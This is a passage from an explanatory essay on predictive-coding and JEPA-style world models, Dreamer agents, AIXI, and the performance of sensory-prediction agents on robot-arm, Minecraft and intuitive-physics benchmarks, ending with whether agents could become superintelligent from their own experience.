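A better algorithm would still leave open what the network should predict. In classic predictive coding, the lowest layer's target is the raw input, which for vision means every pixel. A tennis player cares mostly about the ball, but it might cover only 10 by 10 pixels of a 256-by-256 frame, or 0.15 per cent. If errors are about equally large everywhere, a network that ignored the ball would have barely more total error than one that tracked it perfectly, and would have less if it predicted the court's texture slightly better.

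Adding layers doesn't necessarily help. If each layer learns to predict the details of the one below, those details get passed up the hierarchy, and the higher layers end up representing them instead of what the image shows. PredNet, an influential 2016 network that predicts the next frame of a video, works best when it minimises only the errors in its pixel predictions and uses backpropagation to train the rest of the network. When it minimises errors at every level, as predictive coding theory says the brain does, both its predictions and its representations get worse.

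The networks that Gütlin and colleagues built do much better, and all five trained versions resembled the brain more closely than PredNet did in every visual region the researchers checked. In the main version, each level has to tell the true future input from false alternatives, which takes far less detail than reproducing it exactly. On tests of recognising actions in videos, this version came fairly close to matching standard vision networks.

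Other researchers have the network predict its own later representation instead of reconstructing the input, an approach close to LeCun's JEPA. This creates a new risk that the network will learn to represent every input the same way, since its predictions would then always be correct.

One model of the cortex from 2026 avoids this problem by using three parts. The first encodes each video frame largely independently of earlier frames, the second combines the encodings over time, and the third uses the combination to predict the next encoding. The model was trained on about 5.7 hours of artificial video in which cartoon animals drifted, turned and bounced off walls. Without any labels, it learned representations from which a simple readout could recover the animal's identity, position and speed. When the researchers replaced the video with the model's own predictions after eight frames, the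 model continued the animal's path for another 16 steps, with errors that grew only slowly.

When the researchers had the third part predict the later combination instead of the later encoding, the model did worse, especially on noisy video. They suspect that the model could then produce signals that were easy to predict but had nothing to do with the animals.

In 2025 Alexander Ororbia, Friston and Rao proposed a similar change to predictive coding, called meta-representational predictive coding. Their network takes a series of small glimpses of a picture, and parallel streams learn to predict one another's representations. The network also selects its next glimpse, so its actions partly determine what it learns.

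## How does an agent trained to predict its senses work?

To be an agent, a network that predicts what its camera will show next also needs parts that use those predictions to choose actions. The best-known plan for adding them is LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The paper starts with how quickly people learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to learn that taking a bend too fast makes the car skid. LeCun attributes this to the teenager's existing world model, which lets them predict the skid without having to experience it.

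### Four parts and a loop

The agent needs an encoder, a predictor, a cost function and a planner. The encoder turns a camera image into a representation, which is a list of numbers describing the current state of the world. The predictor takes that representation and a possible action, and returns a representation of the next state. The cost function gives each state a number, which is lower for better states. The planner searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted states have the lowest total.

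Suppose a camera films a trolley on a straight track. The encoder has learned to reduce the picture to the trolley's position s, and the predictor has learned that an action a, which can be −1, 0 or +1, moves the trolley to s + a. The trolley is at 0, and the cost at each step is (s − 2)², which is lowest at s = 2. There are 3³ = 27 possible three-step plans. The plan +1, +1, 0 takes the trolley through positions 1, 2 and 2, for a total cost of 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. Moving right three times overshoots and has a total cost of 2, and waiting for one step before moving right twice has a total cost of 5. The agent chooses the plan with a total cost of 1, but carries out only the first action before taking a new picture and planning again. If the wheels slipped and the trolley is still at 0, the next plan starts from there.

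A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so its planner can't try them all. It can sample some random plans, keep the best, sample new plans similar to those, and repeat. LeCun would rather have the planner calculate how a small change in each action would change the plan's score, then adjust the actions to improve it. This is the same calculation as backpropagation, except that the planner uses it to adjust the actions instead of the model's weights.

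Engineers call this loop model-predictive control and have used it for decades, usually with equations they wrote themselves. In LeCun's design, the agent learns the predictor from data. LeCun writes that other researchers had already formulated almost all of the ideas in his paper.

LeCun divides the cost into two parts. The designers fix the first, the intrinsic cost, which measures how bad the agent's current state is, for example because its battery is low or a joint is under too much force. The second, the critic, is a network that learns to predict the intrinsic cost that will follow from a state, so that the planner doesn't have to simulate the distant future. The design also has a short-term memory, which stores states and their costs, and a "configurator", which adjusts the other parts to the task and sets subgoals. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal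 and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

Planning every movement like this is slow, so the agent can also train a policy, a network that goes straight from a state to an action, to copy the planner's choices. After enough training, the policy can handle routine situations alone or give the planner a good first guess. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) built a version that learns the policy and the predictor together. Its policy proposes several actions, and the planner uses the predictor to compare them.

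### Predicting pictures or predicting representations

The obvious way to train a predictor is to have it predict the next picture, pixel by pixel, and to penalise the squared error. When the future is uncertain, this produces the blurry averages that LeCun objects to. Suppose a ball rolls to −1 or to +1 with equal chance, and a model has to give a single guess g for its position. The average squared error is

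½(g + 1)² + ½(g − 1)² = g² + 1

A guess of +1 or −1 has an average squared error of 2. The lowest possible error, 1, comes from g = 0, which puts the ball in the middle, where it never is. Similarly, a model that predicts pixels makes each pixel the ball might cover half bright, because that pixel is bright half the time. The result is two faint balls instead of one solid one.

Squared error causes the blur, and a model can predict pixels without it. A model that assigns probabilities to several outcomes can put half the probability on each side, and several kinds of video generator can produce one sharp future out of many possible ones. LeCun acknowledges that such methods reduce the blur. The remaining objection is that these models still have to produce every leaf and carpet fibre, whether or not it matters.

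LeCun's alternative is to predict an abstract representation, which is called latent prediction. The joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, encodes both the present and the future and trains a predictor to predict the future's representation from the present's. For a car approaching a fork in the road, the representation could include the car's position, direction and speed but leave out the trees beside the road.

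This solves the problem of the trees but not of the fork. If the representation includes the car's direction, and the predictor gives one answer under squared error, that answer will again be the average of left and right. The encoder could leave out the direction, but a driver behind the car would want to know it. LeCun therefore gives the predictor an extra input z, which represents whatever the present doesn't determine. With z = 0 it predicts that the car goes left, and with z = 1 that it goes right. During training the system picks whichever z fits what happened, and during planning it can try both values.

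The extra input, z, must not carry too much information. If z could be any list of numbers the same length as the representation, the predictor could ignore the present and copy its answer from z. It would then fit every possible future equally well and predict nothing. If z can take only two values, the predictor can produce at most two futures for a given present. LeCun lists several ways to limit z but doesn't know which is best.

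### The encoder that ignores everything

Latent prediction has a more basic problem, because the model produces its own target. In its simplest form, without z, the JEPA loss for an observation oₜ and an action aₜ is

loss = ‖ pred(enc(oₜ), aₜ) − enc(oₜ₊₁) ‖²

If the encoder returns the same list of numbers c for every picture, the predictor can return c too, and the loss is ‖c − c‖² = 0, even though c contains no information about the picture. Researchers call this representation collapse. Training can also drift towards it gradually, since shrinking all the encoder's and predictor's outputs to a tenth of their size cuts the loss to a hundredth without either having learned anything. A model that predicts pixels can't lower its loss this way, because its target is the next picture itself, which training can't change.

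Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, compare the search for remedies to a game of Whac-A-Mole. These are the main ones that researchers used before theirs:

| Remedy | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched pairs | Training pushes apart the representations of pictures that don't belong together | Large representations may need an enormous number of such pairs |
| Teacher and student | The target comes from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which the loss doesn't adjust directly | It needs careful tuning, and the theory behind it is incomplete |
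| Frozen encoder | Developers take an encoder that already works and train only the predictor | The representation can't adapt to the new task |
| VICReg | Each number in the representation has to vary, and different numbers must not be correlated | Some degenerate representations still meet both conditions |

LeJEPA, from November 2025, replaces these with a single rule about the shape of the data. The representations of many pictures, plotted as points, should form a round cloud whose density follows a bell curve in every direction. A cloud with many dimensions is hard to check directly, so the method picks random directions, projects all the points onto each and compares the result with a bell curve. A theorem guarantees that a cloud which passes this test in every direction has the right shape. A constant encoder fails in every direction because all its points land in the same place.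 The full loss is a weighted sum of the prediction error and a penalty for the wrong shape, with one weight to tune.

Balestriero and LeCun chose a round cloud because nobody knows in advance what people will use the representation for. If the points are spread out in some directions and squashed in others, questions that depend on the squashed directions become harder to answer. Balestriero and LeCun proved that a round cloud makes the worst case among these uses as good as possible. Training with their method was stable on more than 60 network designs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a simple classifier using the finished representations was right 79 per cent of the time, although the encoder had trained without labels.

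Das and Chaudhari (2026) showed in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that points with the wrong shape can pass the test more easily than this suggests. They constructed batches of 256 points that used only some of the 64 available dimensions, and adjusted them to get the best possible score. The test accepted every batch that used 48 dimensions and 90 per cent of those that used 32. Checking more directions didn't help, but larger batches did. With 1,024 points, the test rejected the batches that used 48 dimensions.

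Das and Chaudhari also argue that a round cloud is the wrong target. LeJEPA learns from several views of each photograph, such as different crops, and tries to give them similar representations. When a photograph is ambiguous, these representations differ, and the easiest way to reduce the difference is to make them smaller. Their size then indicates how ambiguous the photograph is, but a perfectly round cloud would not allow sizes to vary in this way. When Das and Chaudhari dropped the requirement of a round cloud, their method matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants on ImageNet with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data, and its final accuracy was 1.8 percentage points higher. LeJEPA does prevent the blind encoder, so the dispute is about how much of the available space a representation should use.

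The work described so far used still photographs. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) applied the same penalty to an agent that acts. It trained an encoder with about 5 million parameters and a predictor with about 10 million on recordings of pictures and actions. The recordings contained no rewards, and the actions didn't have to be skilled. Training takes a few hours on one graphics chip.

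The user gives the agent a picture of the goal, such as a block in the right place. The encoder turns the picture into a representation, and the planner ranks plans by the squared distance between that representation and the predicted final state, with smaller distances being better. The planner samples plans as described above, carries out the first few actions of the best one and then plans again, because errors build up when the predictor works from its own predictions. The predictor has no extra input z, which is probably acceptable in tasks like these, where the agent's action determines most of what happens next, but would be a handicap in traffic.

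Distance between representations can also be a misleading measure of how far an agent is from its goal. A robot separated from its goal by a wall may be close to it by this measure but have a long way to travel around the wall. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, describes attempts to fix this by shaping the representations so that a sequence of states follows a straighter path.

### Practising inside the model

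An agent that plans has to search for a good action at every step. The Dreamer family of agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, does most of this work during training. Dreamer learns a world model from records of its own play, including the rewards. It then trains a policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, entirely on experience simulated by the model.

A practice run starts from a state in the records. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next state and its reward, and this continues for perhaps 15 steps. A critic then estimates how much reward would follow. If the run produces no reward, the critic values the final state at 0.8, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 1 per cent, the run is worth 0.99¹⁵ × 0.8, or about 0.69. Training makes actions more likely when they lead to higher values than expected. Part of each predicted state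 is random, so the ball can go left in one practice run and right in the next, and the policy learns to handle both.

In the standard versions, Dreamer's model also has to reconstruct the picture from its representation. This prevents collapse, because a model that gave every picture the same representation couldn't reconstruct them, but it also makes the model spend effort on irrelevant details such as carpets. The agent that Maes and colleagues built can pursue a new goal as soon as it is given a picture of that goal, while a Dreamer policy has to be trained again when the rewards change. Once trained, though, a Dreamer policy acts immediately and no longer needs the model.

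A policy that practises in a model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that the agent can walk through a wall, the policy will learn to walk into it. Training favours whatever earns the most predicted reward, and exploiting a mistake is often the easiest way to earn it. Dreamer usually corrects these mistakes by recording new experience in the real environment and retraining the model, which an agent with only old recordings can't do.

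### Planning at several levels

None of these agents could plan a journey to work one muscle movement at a time. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a trillion (4²⁰) plans of 20 steps. If the agent instead divides the journey into four stages of five steps, with ten possible subgoals for each stage, it can compare 10,000 (10⁴) sequences of subgoals and then search 1,024 (4⁵) short plans for each stage of the sequence it chooses. That is about 14,000 plans in all. The subgoals must be well chosen, because the agent won't find the best route if none of them lies on it.

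LeCun proposes stacking JEPAs so that the lower one predicts detailed states a short time ahead and the upper one predicts vaguer states much further ahead. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. The upper level can predict that the cook will fetch eggs, mix the batter and heat a pan, but the exact path of the cook's hand is predictable only a moment ahead. An "action" at the upper level, such as fetching eggs, is a condition for the lower level to meet. LeCun described planning of this kind as largely unsolved.

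Rao's active predictive coding has a similar structure, based on the anatomy of the brain. Even the areas of the cortex that handle vision send signals to the brain's movement centres. Rao and colleagues therefore propose that every area of the cortex contains two networks, one that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a policy that chooses the action. Each network's output feeds the other, so together they can track what is happening or simulate what might happen next. A higher level adjusts the lower networks themselves, so the choice to go to the kitchen changes both what the lower level predicts and how it acts. In LeCun's design, the higher level instead gives the lower one a condition to meet.

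Rao and colleagues keep the predictor separate from the policy because knowledge of how the world works carries over from one task to the next, while the right actions often don't. They criticise language models for using the same network to predict text and, after further training, to choose what to do. In *Multi-Modal Natural Intelligence through Active Predictive Coding*, Duan, Sathish and colleagues (2026) used a single architecture to recognise objects through a series of eye movements, to find a way to a goal, and to understand and carry out instructions given as sentences. This supports the claim that one design can serve several senses and tasks, but it gives little evidence about whether the design can match the breadth of a language model.

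### A map from predicted views

A predictor could rely on shallow regularities, such as the similarity between one frame and the next. In *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, Gornet and Thomson (2023) tested whether it would learn something about space instead. They built a small world in the video game Minecraft, 40 by 65 units, with a cave, a forest and a river with a bridge. A program moved a camera between random points, and a network learned from about 83,000 samples to predict the next view. The network received only pictures, without coordinates.

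The researchers then trained a separate network to estimate the camera's position from the predictor's internal activity. Its estimates were off by 5 units on average, and more than 80 per cent of the errors were below 7.3 units. For comparison, they trained a network of similar design to compress and redraw single pictures. Position estimates based on this network were less accurate, with 80 per cent of errors below 13.1 units. The comparison network grouped pictures that looked alike, while the predictor grouped pictures taken from nearby spots.

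Individual units in the predictor also resembled the brain's place cells, which respond when an animal is in a particular spot. Each unit was active in its own patch of the world, which covered about a tenth of it on average. The patches overlapped, and the combination of active units identified where the camera was. A simple formula that compared the units active at two places could estimate the direction from one to the other, with an average error of about 31 degrees.

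In another test, the camera moved around a circular corridor that had two identical red rooms. The predictor told the rooms apart and the other network didn't. But the predictor was given the views leading up to each room, while the other network was given only one picture at a time, so the result can't be credited to prediction alone. Gornet and Thomson prove that no method can tell two identical views apart without more information. A fairer comparison would have given both networks the same history. But a network learns to use its history only if its training rewards doing so, and training it to predict the next view does that.

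The predictor learned its map by predicting pixels under squared error, the objective LeCun advises against. So a network can learn about more than pixels from an imperfect objective, at least in a small world where little moves except the camera. Gornet and Thomson use the term "predictive coding" loosely, since they trained the network by backpropagation.

Most of their network was an older type of image network, but it combined earlier views using self-attention, the central mechanism of language models. The agent from Maes and colleagues is closer to an LLM. Its encoder and predictor are both transformers, and the predictor uses only earlier frames, as a language model uses only earlier tokens. LeCun suggested transformers for long-range prediction in 2022, and Rao and colleagues say each of their predictors could be a transformer. These agents differ from language models mainly in their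 data and in what they learn to predict.

### Prediction supplies no goals

The Minecraft network had a map but no goal, so the program had to choose its routes. Better prediction wouldn't have given it a goal, just as a perfect weather forecast doesn't determine whether someone wants rain or sunshine.

Prediction error makes a poor goal. An agent that acted only to keep its errors low could sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing would surprise it. An agent that sought out errors in order to learn might never leave a television tuned to static. Friston's active inference avoids the dark room because its predictions include goals, such as being fed, but someone or something still has to supply those goals.

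Each of the agents above gets its goals from outside the predictor. Maes and colleagues supply a picture as the goal, Dreamer receives rewards, and LeCun's design has the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests designers could build drives into the intrinsic cost, such as curiosity, a liking for human company and discomfort at people's pain. They would also prevent the agent from changing it, so that the agent's behaviour doesn't drift. Defining such drives precisely enough for a machine is a separate problem, which LeCun doesn't attempt to solve in the paper.

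A language model's training to predict text doesn't give it goals either. In 2022 LeCun wrote that specifying a goal on the fly was essentially impossible in such models. Users of today's agents can specify one by typing a sentence, because developers later trained the models to follow instructions. Language is a convenient way to state a goal, and an agent without language would have to get its goals from pictures, rewards or built-in drives.

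### AIXI and the case in principle

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent, AIXI, that learns entirely from what it perceives and the rewards it receives. It doesn't need any human text. At each step AIXI considers every computer program that could be running its environment and discards those that don't reproduce everything it has perceived so far, given the actions it took. It then judges each possible policy π by

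V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(q, π)

where the sum runs over the remaining programs q, ℓ(q) is the length of a program in bits, and R(q, π) is the total reward that the policy would earn, up to some horizon, if q were the true environment. AIXI acts on the policy with the highest value.

The factor 2^(−ℓ(q)) is a mathematical form of Occam's razor. Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one gets 2³, or eight, times as much weight. A policy that earns a reward of 1 in the shorter program's world and nothing in the other has a value proportional to 8 × 1 = 8. A second policy earns nothing in the shorter program's world and 10 in the longer one's, so its value is proportional to 1 × 10 = 10. AIXI chooses the second policy, even though the longer program has only one-eighth the weight of the shorter one.

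This one formula covers perception, prediction and planning. AIXI would learn to produce proofs or medicines in an environment that rewarded them, if its experience gave it enough information. It would also learn a language if the people around it spoke one and understanding them increased its reward. So superintelligence does not logically require training on human text.

Nobody can build AIXI, however. It would have to run every possible program, but some never finish, and no general method can tell which ones, so no computer can calculate V exactly. Hutter described a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but the work for each action doubles with every extra bit of length. With programs of up to 1,000 bits, which is shorter than this paragraph, each action would take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Even the ideal version has weaknesses. It treats the agent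 as separate from its environment, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of programming language, which determines how long each program is, can make AIXI behave badly forever.

AIXI also doesn't show which data a real machine should learn from. It can do without text because it has unlimited computing power, which would also be enough to build a nearly perfect predictor of text.

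## How well do agents trained to predict their senses perform?

Since 2025, researchers have built sensory-prediction agents that control real robot arms and play long video games. Most of the tasks are short, and the success rates depend a lot on how much help the agent gets.

### Robot arms that plan

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the network had to predict representations of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings to predict the effect of each movement.

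They tested the system on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the recordings. To choose a movement, the system ran ten rounds of simulation. In each round, it tried 800 candidates in its world model and compared the predicted results with a photograph of the goal. The table gives the success rate over 20 attempts. Octo, a policy that copies demonstrations, had learned from far more robot data.

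| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 |

These rates are rough. With 20 attempts, a score of 80 per cent is consistent with a true rate from about 56 to 94 per cent. The arm did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, even though the longer task begins with a grasp, and chance may explain the difference.

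The arm also had help from the researchers, who gave it three photographs for the pick-and-place tasks, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. They chose the camera's position by trying several until one worked. Planning took 16 seconds per movement, so planning the 18 movements of a pick-and-place attempt took nearly five minutes.

Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, to the same robot data. It needed four minutes per movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. That supports LeCun's case for predicting representations instead of pictures. But Nvidia had not designed Cosmos to control robots, and it was so slow that the researchers tried only a tenth as many movements with it.

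*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removed the intermediate photographs and used a much larger predictor, with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Given only a photograph of the finished task and controlling a real arm, it grasped an object in 67 per cent of attempts, lifted one in 50 per cent, and picked one up and placed it in 27 per cent. The last figure is far below V-JEPA 2's, and the missing photographs probably account for much of the difference.

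They also trained smaller versions, and in simulation the abilities appeared in a regular order. Models learned to move the arm after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, and to keep hold of an object while moving after about 3 × 10²⁰. Getting around an obstacle took at least 10²¹, and pushing an object towards a target took 10²².

A scaling law that the researchers fitted to the smaller models predicted the larger models' errors closely. It has the form

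L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C)

where L is the prediction error, C is the amount of computing, E is the error that would remain with unlimited computing, and the other letters are fitted constants. For recordings of a real arm, E is 0.218. The curve gives about 0.223 for the largest training run, so more computing alone would reduce the error by only about 2 per cent. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress will probably need more varied robot data. They did lower the floor in another way, by training the models to predict ten steps ahead from their own output instead of two.

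### Robots built on language models

Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind start instead from a model that has already learned from text and pictures. They train it further on recorded demonstrations until it can turn a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", into movements. Researchers call the result a vision-language-action model. In its basic form, it imitates the demonstrators and does not predict what will happen next.

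Zholus and colleagues ran two of Physical Intelligence's models on the same kind of arm, with these success rates in per cent:

| Model | Form of the goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Photograph | 67 | 50 | 27 |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Photograph | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| π0.5 | Sentence | 5 | 0 | 53 |
| π0-FAST | Sentence | 22 | 12 | 40 |

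The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the goals took different forms and the language-based models had extra training on data from this type of arm. Still, the language-based models did best on the hardest task and badly on the easier ones. The researchers suspect that the verb "lift" is rare in the robot recordings, most of which show someone moving an object from one place to another. The text used to train the language model inside π0.5 must have contained "lift" many times, so if the researchers are right, learning the word from text wasn't enough for the robot to perform the movement.

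Language-based robots have also attempted more varied work. In 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Meta's tests of V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA on real hardware used only single arms and a few simple tasks.

The two approaches can be combined. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) reports that adding V-JEPA 2's representations to a vision-language-action model raised its success rate by 7.4 per cent on one standard set of tasks and 6.7 per cent on another. When a real robot was tested on putting a yellow bowl on a plate, the combined system beat the original despite using a fifth as many demonstrations. Zholus and colleagues mention a robot called τ₀-VLA, which uses a world model to score the subtasks its policy might try next.

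*JEPA-ICL* (2026) describes a robot that watches a video of a person doing the task instead of reading a description. After training on 45 tasks, it succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts at them, compared with 74.5 per cent for Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, which read a caption. But the same policy scored about 8 percentage points lower without the video, so better instructions may account for the whole 6.5-point lead.

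### Diamonds from recorded play

It is hard to tell how much of a real robot's skill comes from language training, because its makers also trained it on pictures and demonstrations. An experiment in Minecraft separates these influences better. To mine a diamond, a player has to gather wood, stone and iron, craft a series of tools and dig deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

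An earlier version of Dreamer, the agent that practises inside its own world model, had already found diamonds without any human data by playing the game for 100 million steps, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). A robot can't safely learn that way in a kitchen, so in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 without letting it play the game. It learned a world model from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and then practised inside the model.

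Dreamer 4 then played 1,000 games of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and it found a diamond in 0.7 per cent, or about seven games. The iron pickaxe is the last tool it needs to mine a diamond, and about one in 40 of the games in which it made that pickaxe produced a diamond. Dreamer 4 didn't have to work out the order of the steps, because a fixed list of prompts led it from one subtask to the next. Its rewards came from labelled events in the recordings.

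Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer 4 with an agent built on Google's Gemma 3, which learned to copy the same players and made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games. The Gemma agent did better than one that learned to copy the players from scratch, so its earlier training on text and pictures helped. But an agent that copied the players using Dreamer 4's world model did better still, even before any practice. Predicting Minecraft video was therefore better preparation for playing Minecraft than Gemma's much larger general training. However, the world model was trained only on Minecraft video, and few tasks have 2,541 hours of matching video to train on.

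Data on actions is scarce because internet videos rarely record which keys someone pressed or how their muscles moved. Dreamer 4's world model still got 85 to 100 per cent of the benefit of having all the actions, depending on the measure, when only 100 hours of the recordings included them. It could also predict the effects of actions in parts of the game where its training data included only video.

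People can also play inside the world model. In a test of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, it simulated 14 well enough for a player to finish them, compared with 5 for the best earlier model. But its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

### Small agents and longer plans

Maes and colleagues also tested the same ideas on a much smaller scale, trying LeWorldModel, an agent with 15 million parameters, on four simulated tasks. It planned in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as a rival that relies on a large frozen encoder, and did better than that rival at pushing a T-shaped block into place. It did worse than its rivals on the simplest task, moving a dot from one room to another. Its representation recorded the dot's position accurately, so its difficulty was with prediction or planning. In three of the tasks,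 including the dot task, the goal was only 25 time steps away.

To reach distant goals, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) uses the stack of predictors that LeCun, a co-author, had proposed. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18 per cent of attempts with one level and 73 per cent with three, and the three-level version used less computing. As LeCun had hoped, the upper levels retained the robot's position but not the pose of its legs. Adding a fourth level lowered the success rate to 63 per cent. Three levels also did badly at pushing the block, probably because the recordings were too short to teach the top level much. The team also trained a version on recordings of a real robot, but evaluated its plans only offline.

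Success rates still vary widely with the design. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes a model that divides a scene into objects before predicting it. The model succeeded at 86.1 per cent of a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2 per cent for V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of Meta's model.

### Telling possible events from impossible ones

Psychologists study what babies know about objects by showing them impossible events, such as a ball passing through a wall, and timing how long they look. With a predictive model, researchers can instead measure the prediction error and treat it as surprise. LeWorldModel passed a simple test of this kind. Its error rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place, and much less when an object changed colour.

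*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that uses realistic computer-generated videos. Each scene has four versions. For example, a ball rolls down a path, hits some bricks and changes course in one version, and passes straight through them in another. The other two versions show the same movements without the bricks, so the straight path is possible and the sudden turn is impossible. A model therefore can't succeed just by recognising a type of movement. The object also disappears from view for part of the video, so the model has to remember it.

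People judged 96.4 per cent of the videos correctly. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 55.6 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The models' scores are the best of several runs, so they overstate typical performance. The original V-JEPA scored 98.3 per cent on an older physics test with simpler scenes, but only 53.8 per cent on this one.

Later studies trained small networks, called probes, to tell possible from impossible events using the models' internal activity. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), a probe using V-JEPA 2's representations was right about 58 per cent of the time. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tested more models, and all scored between roughly 55 and 68 per cent. Video generators did about as well as V-JEPA 2 and similar encoders, so predicting representations has not given a clear advantage on this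 test.

Training on footage closer to a child's own experience hasn't solved the problem either. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) cites a model trained on SAYCam, a collection of video from cameras that small children wore. The model had limited success on IntPhys 2. The paper also questions how researchers measure surprise, because they usually average the error over a large area or a long stretch of video, so a high score may reflect something other than the impossible event.

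*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes a test called MVP that blocks shortcuts in another way. The test pairs two nearly identical videos with the same question but opposite answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Guessing between two possible answers would get 25 per cent of the pairs right. V-JEPA 2, connected to a language model, got 44.5 per cent.

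Other results are more favourable. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) reports that models can match people's accuracy on physical reasoning about videos, but with different strategies. V-JEPA 2 also anticipates well what a person in a kitchen will do one second later. Its five guesses from a list of 3,568 actions included the right one 39.7 per cent of the time, averaged across actions. The previous best system, which used a language model and had 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6 per cent.

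Bordes and colleagues tested language models from 2025 or earlier, so their results don't show how well current ones would do.

### The dishwasher and the driving test

In his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun argued that AI lacked something important. Language models could pass the bar exam, he said, but no machine could learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher as easily as a ten-year-old, or learn to drive as quickly as a teenager.

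The published robot results don't come close to meeting the first challenge. An arm that handles each object correctly 80 per cent of the time would clear a table of 20 objects without a mistake about once in 87 attempts. It could try again after missing a spoon, but not after dropping a glass. The robots that tidied homes in 2025 could do more, but they had learned from many more demonstrations than a child needs.

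Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. But LeCun's claim is about how quickly a teenager learns to drive, and the taxis' developers needed years of work and millions of miles of driving. World models play a supporting role in automated driving. Zholus and colleagues note that the company Wayve has built world models with billions of parameters, which it uses to simulate driving and test systems offline.

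LeCun's examples also count against the systems he favours. A 17-year-old has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a video collection more than ten times as long, plus 62 hours of robot data, and it still failed to grasp a cup about a third of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because teenagers have also spent those hours acting, touching things and being corrected. LeCun's examples are good evidence that people learn in a way that machines don't yet match, but they don't show that JEPA learns in that way.

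### Where AMI Labs stands

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* observed that it had no product or research results at the time.

Alexandre LeBrun, AMI's chief executive, said the company would begin with fundamental research and was not the kind of start-up that "can release a product in three months". He also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model company to raise money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. By September, AMI was still in a "research and building phase" and not discussing products, according to Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, quoted in ClawBeat's *World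 model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

AMI has started to publish research. The H-JEPA paper lists the company as an affiliation for all five of its authors, including LeCun and Rabbat, and four of them also belong to a university or research institute. Shortly before the company's launch, LeCun and some of its future staff released VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model for images and text. LeMagIT reports that it matched 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images while needing almost three times fewer decoding operations. But the largest JEPA predictor so far is the one in Meta's RoboJEPA.

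### Nothing yet on research, programming or abstract reasoning

None of these experiments asked a sensory-prediction agent to prove a theorem, write a program or plan a scientific study. Most of the agents couldn't receive such a request. RoboJEPA, for example, takes no text and accepts a goal only as a photograph, which can show a cup on a plate but not a proof that nobody has found. V-JEPA 2 can answer questions about videos once researchers connect it to a language model, and its developers also suggest using language to state a robot's goals.

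These results leave open whether such agents could do intellectual work. Researchers have trained them on films of kitchens, games and robot arms, which wouldn't be expected to teach them algebra. But superintelligence concerns intellectual work, so the results would count as progress towards it only if what the agents learn about objects also helped them with abstract problems, and none of the experiments tested whether it does.

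## Could an agent become superintelligent from its own experience alone?

Machines that learned nothing from people have become far better than people at board games, a kind of intellectual work. They did it by reinforcement learning, a method that Silver and Sutton want to extend to everything else. Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, agents learned by trial and error, mostly inside games. Language models came out of the era of human data. In the era of experience, which they think is about to begin, agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years.

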